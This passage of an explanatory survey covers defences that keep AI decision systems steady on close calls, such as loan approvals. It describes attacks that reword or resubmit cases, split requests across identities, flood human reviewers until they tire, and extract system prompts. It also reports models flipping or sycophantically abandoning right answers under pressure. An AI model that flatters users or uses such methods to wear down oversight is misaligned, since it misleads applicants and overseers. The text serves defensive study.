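A second model can rewrite each case as a plain list of facts before the deciding model sees it. This should remove surface changes in wording and can weaken some cues that sway the model. In *SWAY* (2026), six models mostly agreed more with a position when the wording nudged them toward it than when it nudged them away. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that first-person opinions sway models more than third-person ones. Changing "I think I deserve this loan" to "the applicant believes the loan is deserved" might therefore help, though leaving the opinion out would be safer.

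The best evidence that restating cases helps comes from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, where putting the probabilities in a standard form prevented most of the changes in advice. But probabilities are unusually easy to standardise, and a family quarrel has no equally obvious neutral description. Many verdicts changed when researchers put the Reddit posts in the third person, though the researchers also changed the labels. Restating every case in the same style would treat people more alike, but it could push all the decisions in one direction.

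The rewriting model also reads the attacker's text, so a persuasive application may influence which facts it includes. If its summary changes each time, a repeat applicant gets another chance at a favorable decision unless the operator stores the summary. It also can't remove an argument without removing something the decision-maker may need to hear. In tests of a different attack, which plants documents for AI search systems to find, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that paraphrasing users' queries had little effect, and that attackers who expected the paraphrasing fully restored the attack's effectiveness.

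### Averaging over paraphrases

The operator can have a model paraphrase the case several times and combine the decisions, rather than rely on one restatement. Suppose an attacker's exact wording shifts the log-odds by 1.0, and the shift disappears in any paraphrase. Averaging the log-odds over the original and four paraphrases reduces the shift to 0.2, while asking about the original five times leaves it at 1.0. If the shift comes from an argument, every faithful paraphrase keeps it.

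A paraphrase can also change the case being decided. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although an AI judge had approved them all. Repeating one instruction more times can only reduce noise, but a bad set of paraphrases can make the average decision worse.

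Other studies have reworded the operator's instructions without changing the case. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that majority votes over ten versions of the instructions reached an agreement score of 0.95, but warned that the result can be consistently wrong. Such a vote may also do little against an attacker, because the attacker's text stays the same under every version of the instructions.

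*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ways of combining scores from reworded instructions. Keeping only items on which more than half the versions agreed gave the closest match to human scores, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 across three datasets, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a simple average. But this method drops the other items, which are likely to include the close calls. When the researchers used the average for those items, the advantage remained on only one dataset. Combining all the versions cost five times as much as using one.

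### Limiting attempts and detecting similar requests

A limit on attempts restricts both repetition and rewording, and it takes the operator almost no effort. It is less effective on close calls than it sounds, since an applicant with a 45% chance on each attempt still has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. It also hurts honest applicants who made a mistake on the first form.

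The obvious way around a limit is to use another identity. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten history-based policies against attackers who split a harmful task between identities that the service couldn't link. Every policy either failed to stop them or blocked too many honest requests. A bank that verifies its customers can enforce a limit more easily than a chatbot service that accepts any email address. Charging for new accounts also helps, though it puts off honest users too.

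Operators can also look for series of related queries that suggest an attack. The idea comes from image recognition, where attackers often send a classifier thousands of slightly altered pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the sequence instead of judging each picture separately. It combined this with existing defences against transferred images, which an attacker can prepare without sending the target a suspicious series of queries.

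Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe later systems that stored recent queries and flagged new ones that were too similar. They show that such systems have to accept more false alarms to detect more attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that these defenses could not yet be relied on to stop attacks.

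Language-model researchers have since taken up the idea. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that many existing defences had trouble recognising harmful patterns of use, but those that examined a user's history showed promise. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), Nayan, Ji and colleagues built a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, looks for unusually large groups of linked queries, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether a group is an attack. It caught 91% to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones.

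Those results don't carry over well to close calls. The similarity stage starts only once a group contains 30 related queries. An attacker with a 45% chance per try would almost certainly have succeeded by then, since the chance of 30 straight failures is about 1 in 60 million. Before then, the detector checks each query separately for signs of an attempt to extract instructions, which a reworded loan application doesn't contain. A search for a reliable wording takes more than a thousand answers, so this kind of detector might stop it early. But the attacker can spread the search over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues exclude from their tests, or run it on another model.

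False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one request in 100 is part of an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attack requests and wrongly flags 3.4% of the others, about 78% of its alarms will be false. An operator who automatically blocks people based on those alarms would then block mostly honest people.

### Using a fixed rule for near-ties

An operator can also ask the model several times and, if neither option has a clear lead, apply a fixed rule, such as refusing the loan, leaving an existing benefit in place or asking a person to decide. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, in which the system declined to answer if no option was probable enough.

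Suppose a lender approves a loan only if at least 11 of 15 answers favour it, and otherwise refuses, the cautious option. The table compares this rule with a simple majority.

| Share of single answers favouring approval | Approved by a majority of 15 | Approved if at least 11 of 15 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost never |
| 45% | 35% | 3% |
| 60% | 79% | 22% |
| 70% | 95% | 52% |
| 81% | 99.7% | 86% |

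An applicant at 45% who sends five fresh requests now succeeds about 12% of the time instead of 88%. If the lender also remembers its first decision, the chance stays at 3%.

But the rule has moved the boundary without removing it. An applicant at 70%, who used to be fairly safe, now has a 52% chance, and a push of 0.6 raises it to 86%. A wider tie band would only move the uncertain cases further out.

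The rule also helps anyone who wants the default outcome. If a rival's input lowers the share of favourable answers from 81% to 70%, the chance of approval falls from 86% to 52%. Under a simple majority, it would fall only from 99.7% to 95%. When the default is to change nothing, those who benefit from the current arrangement only have to lower the share of favourable answers enough to prevent approval.

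The operator also needs a reliable way to recognise a tie, and asking the model whether it is unsure doesn't provide one. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), no AI judge reported confidence low enough to count as an abstention in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement within a panel of judges didn't help either, as its correlation with later flips was only 0.02. *Cherry-pick Override* reports that AI judges too rarely give verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow them. Repeated answers from the deciding model are a better measure, for the reasons given earlier, but they make each case cost more.

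Some voting systems collect extra answers until a tie breaks. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes both this method and the alternative, which is to record no consensus. On a true close call, extra answers produce a winner only by chance, so recording no consensus is safer.

How wide the band should be depends on the cost of leaving a case undecided. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* adds the two costs together:

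L = P(wrong) + c × P(abstain)

Let c be the harm of abstaining as a fraction of the harm of a wrong decision. For one Qwen judge, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced wrong decisions by about 13 percentage points but increased abstentions by about 15. On those estimates, the change was worthwhile if c was below 0.87, though the data clearly supported it only for c below about 0.17.

### Can an attacker flood the human reviewers?

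Sending near-ties to people uses human judgment where the model is least steady, but it can create a lot of work. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models. It also left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

An attacker can tire reviewers by submitting many harmless borderline cases before the harmful one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the system escalated 88% of routine requests to the reviewer, 50 harmless requests were enough to get a harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't succeed until the attacker had sent about 100. Escalating everything was also less safe than escalating about two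 thirds of requests. These results depend on the assumed pattern of fatigue, so they show how flooding could work but don't measure how often real reviewers would fail.

Limiting approval requests helps, but not enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that request flooding always succeeded without limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. Under the paper's assumptions about fatigue, attackers succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked for approval of everything and 62% of the time when it never asked.

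The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes returning cases to the AI when the human expert is badly fatigued. That is sensible when applicants are honest, but an attacker could use it to return a near-tie to the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests responding to a flood of cases by narrowing what the AI may do or requiring a second approver, and recording who gave each approval by name. Making cases wait is also safer than letting the model decide, but it also delays honest applicants.

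A human reviewer may also find the case a close call, so a rejected applicant who can resubmit and reach a different reviewer may get a different decision. To prevent this, the operator has to save and reuse human decisions as well as the model's.

### Comparing the measures

The table applies to close calls in which the operator uses only one of the measures and any transferred inputs come from practice on another model.

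| Measure | Resampling | Rewording | Transferred inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers to identical text | Stops it | No protection | No protection |
| Majority of 15 answers | Weak protection | Can magnify a wording that works | Can magnify their effect |
| Remembered decision | Stops it | Stops it if the system recognises the case | No protection on the first request |
| Neutral restatement | Little protection unless stored | Removes many surface changes, but not arguments | Weakens those that depend on exact words |
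| Averaging over paraphrases | Weak protection | Weakens the effect of exact words | Weakens those that depend on exact words |
| Limit on attempts | Limits the number of draws | Limits the number of wordings | No protection on the first request |
| Detecting similar requests | Usually too late | May stop a long search | No protection |
| Fixed rule for near-ties | Strong in the middle of the band, weak at its edge | Requires a larger push from the middle | Requires a larger push from the middle |

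## Can a model be made to hold a close call steady?

On the evidence so far, models can be made only partly steady on close calls. Two methods published in 2026 made small models less sensitive to particular framings, but one worked best on questions where the model could decline to choose, and the other sometimes made decisions less accurate. Training can make a model repeat its verdicts more often without making it harder to steer.

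### Training for the same answer

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer to different versions of a prompt. The developer collects the model's own answer to a plain prompt, then adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as a user's guess, and trains the model to still give its original answer.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) tested two ways of doing this, matching either the model's written answers or its internal activations. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's beliefs, by about the same amount, but matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks. In that research, the model usually has a good response to return to, such as a correct answer or a refusal, whereas a close call has no such response.

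Suppose a model approves an application 50% of the time, but 80% of the time when a flattering sentence is added. The developer collects many of the model's answers to the plain version and trains it to give those answers when the sentence is present. Half of them are approvals, so if the training worked perfectly, the approval rate would return to 50%. The sentence would no longer matter, but the decision would still be random. To make it consistent, the developer would have to pick one answer and train the model to give it every time.

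A model trained for steadiness can also still flip many of its answers. After such training, the medical-image model changed about 13% of its answers when the questions were reworded.

### Making the model consider the opposite wording

An operator who can't retrain a model can change its instructions. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had models reconsider each answer in four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
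2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, so "Who was acting calmly?" might become "Who was acting irrationally?"
3. It reads both versions and writes a guideline for answering them consistently.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

*Framing disparity* is a model's bias under positive wording minus its bias under negative wording. On the social-bias test BBQ, DeFrame cut this disparity by 92% on average across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B on questions about disability, the disparity fell from 41.4 points to 2.7.

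These BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" is always correct. DeFrame's guideline is to give an answer like that whenever the evidence is insufficient. A model that answered "unknown" every time would have no disparity, so the result is weak evidence about decisions where the model must choose.

Lim and colleagues also used 18,900 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve an insurance claim or, in the opposite wording, to reject it. The average size of the disparity between women and men fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in log-odds, but it grew in three of the eight models. Most of the improvement came from Qwen2.5-7B, without which the average fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. On open-ended questions about stereotypes, the gap in harmful answers between the two wordings fell from 2.8 percentage points to 1.1.

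Framing disparity can also miss flips, because it compares how a model treats different groups. A model that approved everyone under one wording and rejected everyone under the other would have a disparity of zero.

DeFrame would probably give little protection against a cue hidden in an application. Its second step replaces one evaluative phrase in the question and leaves the rest unchanged, including the attacker's text. Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame only on positive and negative wordings. They also found framing disparity in five larger models, with 30 to 72 billion parameters, but didn't try DeFrame on them.

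### Removing a framing from inside the model

Someone who runs an open model can change its internal activations as well as its instructions. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did both in *Framing Matters*. They started with 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between roles, such as work and family. They used language models to rewrite these in three ways, aiming to preserve the facts. The new versions emphasised a value such as security, made consequences seem immediate or distant, or described an option more vividly. They designed each framing to favour the option the tested model had not chosen at first.

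The researchers took the majority of ten answers as the model's decision. Emphasising a value flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while ordinary paraphrases flipped 18% to 22%. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

Their method, VALIGN, has three stages:

1. The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions and record its activations about two thirds of the way through the network. This gives a direction w.
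2. They compare the activations for framed and plain versions of each case, and find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, that best capture the changes caused by time framing and vividness.
3. When the model makes a decision, an instruction tells it to look past the presentation and rely on its core values. Software also adds w to the activations and removes whatever lies along the other four directions.

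If h is the model's original activation and α sets how strongly to add w, the new activation is

h′ = h + αw − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

The table shows the share of decisions that flipped with no protection, with a general instruction to rely on values, and with the full method.

| Model | No protection | Instruction only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
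| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

On Qwen, the instruction alone produced nearly all of the improvement, so an operator without access to the activations could get most of the benefit. But the instruction had to be in the system prompt. Placing it just before or after the case slightly increased flips on Llama and Mistral.

Instructing the models instead to evaluate the options objectively raised the flip rate above 50% on all three. This may not have made them more sensitive to framing, because two unrelated answers to an evenly balanced question would also differ half the time. Hwang and colleagues say that such prompts changed the models' answers to the unframed cases too.

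Emphasising a value partly tests whether the method works on framings it wasn't built for, because the four directions came from time framing and vividness. When a value was emphasised, flips fell from 39.9% to 12.8% on Llama, 36.3% to 31.5% on Mistral and 47.2% to 32.5% on Qwen. But removing the four directions didn't contribute to Llama's improvement, because its flip rate was 11.9% without that step. Under time framing and vividness, however, leaving out the step raised Llama's flip rates to 45.6% and 32.5%, well above those of the unprotected model. Removing directions therefore seems to help only against framings that the developer has anticipated.

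The full method also reduced flips on Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers combined two framings, from 28.1% to 15.7% for one pair and from 30.6% to 12.8% for another. When the model had to choose among three patients instead of two, flips under time framing fell from 83.6% to 24.2%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall rate fell from 86.1% to 38.2%. That result is harder to interpret because the starting rate was three times the smaller model's, and the final rate was still higher than the smaller model's rate without the method.

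Fewer flips didn't always mean better decisions. On the role conflicts, which have a designated correct answer, VALIGN lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18.8 points when the case emphasised a value. Llama's accuracy fell under all three framings, by up to 14.3 points, while Qwen's rose under all three, by up to 16.5.

VALIGN may also have made Llama more decisive in general. Emphasising a value flipped 12.8% of Llama's decisions with VALIGN, fewer than the 18.0% that paraphrasing flipped without it. An operator might welcome that, but a decisive model can still be easy to steer.

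### How a model can become decisive and no harder to steer

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to improve a small Gemma 4 model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both competing duties as formally encoded. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from one assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training reinforced the ones it preferred.

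The researchers tested the trained model on the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, on posts asking for everyday advice, and on fables:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flipped by reversing the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
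| Choosing the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model gave firmer answers, but it was no better at forming an independent view and slightly more likely to accept the user's account of the problem. The model scored its own answers, but the increase also appeared when a larger Gemma model rescored them, at 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.0). The study tested only one size of model and trained each version once, although two variants of the training both made verdicts steadier without improving judgment.

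The extra steadiness didn't carry over to a related task either. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

Giving the untrained model four selected examples had more extreme effects. Reversing the options then flipped only 2.1% of its verdicts, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

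The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one from whatever premises are most readily available, usually the user's. They haven't tested this explanation. The log-odds formula shows that the same thing could happen even if the model didn't rely more on the user's premises.

Suppose a case has a log-odds margin of 0.2 toward yes, and a framing can shift it by 0.6 in either direction. The model says yes 69% of the time with the favourable framing and 40% with the unfavourable one. If training then triples all the log-odds, much as lowering the temperature would, the rates become 92% and 23%. Repeated answers to either version agree more often, but the framing changes the rate of yes answers by 69 percentage points instead of 29.

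Chance could also account for the drop in flips when the options were reversed. Suppose every scenario were equally close and order had no effect. The flip rate would then fall from 14.3% to 6.6% if the model gave its preferred answer 97% of the time instead of 92%. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model has become harder to tip, which would require pushes to move its choice rate less.

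### What should a steady model still respond to?

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured both resistance to misleading pushes and openness to helpful ones, to tell good judgment from stubbornness. They asked nine models two-choice factual and moral questions, then repeated the questions with a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. They collected 972,000 responses to the questions that included such a claim.

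Their measure, *compliance asymmetry*, is a ratio:

A = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful push / share of right answers abandoned after a misleading push

A ratio of 1 means the model follows both kinds of push equally often. A higher ratio is better, but the two rates also matter. A model that corrects 2% of its mistakes and abandons 1% of its right answers has the same ratio as one that corrects 80% and abandons 40%.

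| Questions | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all nine models | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral, all nine models | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |
| Factual, GPT-4o | 6.4% | 20.9% | 3.26 |
| Moral, GPT-4o | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |

The ratios given for all nine models together are averages of the models' individual ratios. Dividing the average rates instead gives only 1.26 for factual questions, and three of the nine models had a ratio below 1 on those questions.

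Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell good pushes from bad ones on factual questions but not on moral ones. The moral result is weaker evidence than it appears, because before any push the models agreed with the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, the "helpful" and "misleading" pushes differ only in a label the model can't detect, and the ratio will be about 1 however good the model's moral judgment is. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, so the questions or their format may be part of the problem.

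A high factual ratio doesn't prove that a model recognises good advice either. Models may give their right answers more consistently than their wrong ones. If a model gives a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 75% of the time, the same push of 1.5 against each will make it give the other answer 19% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The model would then look selective without recognising which advice was good.

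There is better evidence that moral answers are easier to overturn than factual ones. When models gave the right answer a probability above 90%, misleading claims overturned 41.2% of those answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. Low confidence therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

Changing the instructions didn't make the models more selective. Asking them to reason first increased both helpful and harmful changes. Telling them to judge independently of what others think reduced both by almost the same amount, so an operator who used that instruction to block false claims would also block useful corrections.

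Neither answer to a close call is right, so the target has to be defined differently. Relevant reasons should be able to persuade the model, but nothing else should sway it. Chun and Elkins found roughly this on clear cases, where models usually changed their answers to fit a changed fact but hardly responded to a personal story. Running the same test on close calls would show whether a steadier model can still be persuaded by relevant reasons.

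Anyone who uses consistency training has to decide beforehand which additions to a prompt should change the model's answer. Some are easy to classify, such as a changed company name or a new medical result. An expert's opinion is harder, because it may be real evidence or made up by someone who wants a favourable answer. A model trained to ignore all such claims would be harder to fool, but it would also dismiss a doctor who had spotted its mistake.

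### Is a steady answer to an even question arbitrary?

Even if a developer gets a model to always give the same verdict on an evenly balanced case, the losing side can fairly call that verdict arbitrary, because nothing in the case favours it. Fixing the verdict during training justifies it no better than tossing a coin in court would. The steady answer may also seem better founded than it is. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that a model like theirs would put a user's premises into confident language, and that consistency checks would hide the risk.

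The best reply is that applicants gain nothing by asking again if the answer never changes. If the model approves a case 45% of the time, an applicant who keeps asking will almost certainly be approved, while one with an identical case who asks once is more likely to be refused. The only difference between them is persistence, or the money to pay for more applications. A fixed answer may be arbitrary, but it treats both applicants alike. Filing deadlines are defensible for a similar reason, since everyone faces the same date even if the choice of date is arbitrary.

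This reply works only if the answer also stays the same when someone rewords the case. Otherwise, applicants can still shop around by rewriting.

A fixed answer also has a drawback when many people have similar cases. If a lender's model refuses every application of a certain evenly balanced kind, it may turn down a thousand people, whereas random decisions would have approved about half of them. Neither approach has better reasons behind it, but refusing all of them amounts to a lending policy that nobody chose.

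Preventing people from shopping for answers therefore justifies storing the decision in each case and reusing it, but not training the model to sound certain. A choice rate that stays near 50% under irrelevant rewording and moves when a relevant fact changes is more useful, because it lets the operator see that the case is close. People can then decide how to break ties, publish the rule and let applicants challenge it.
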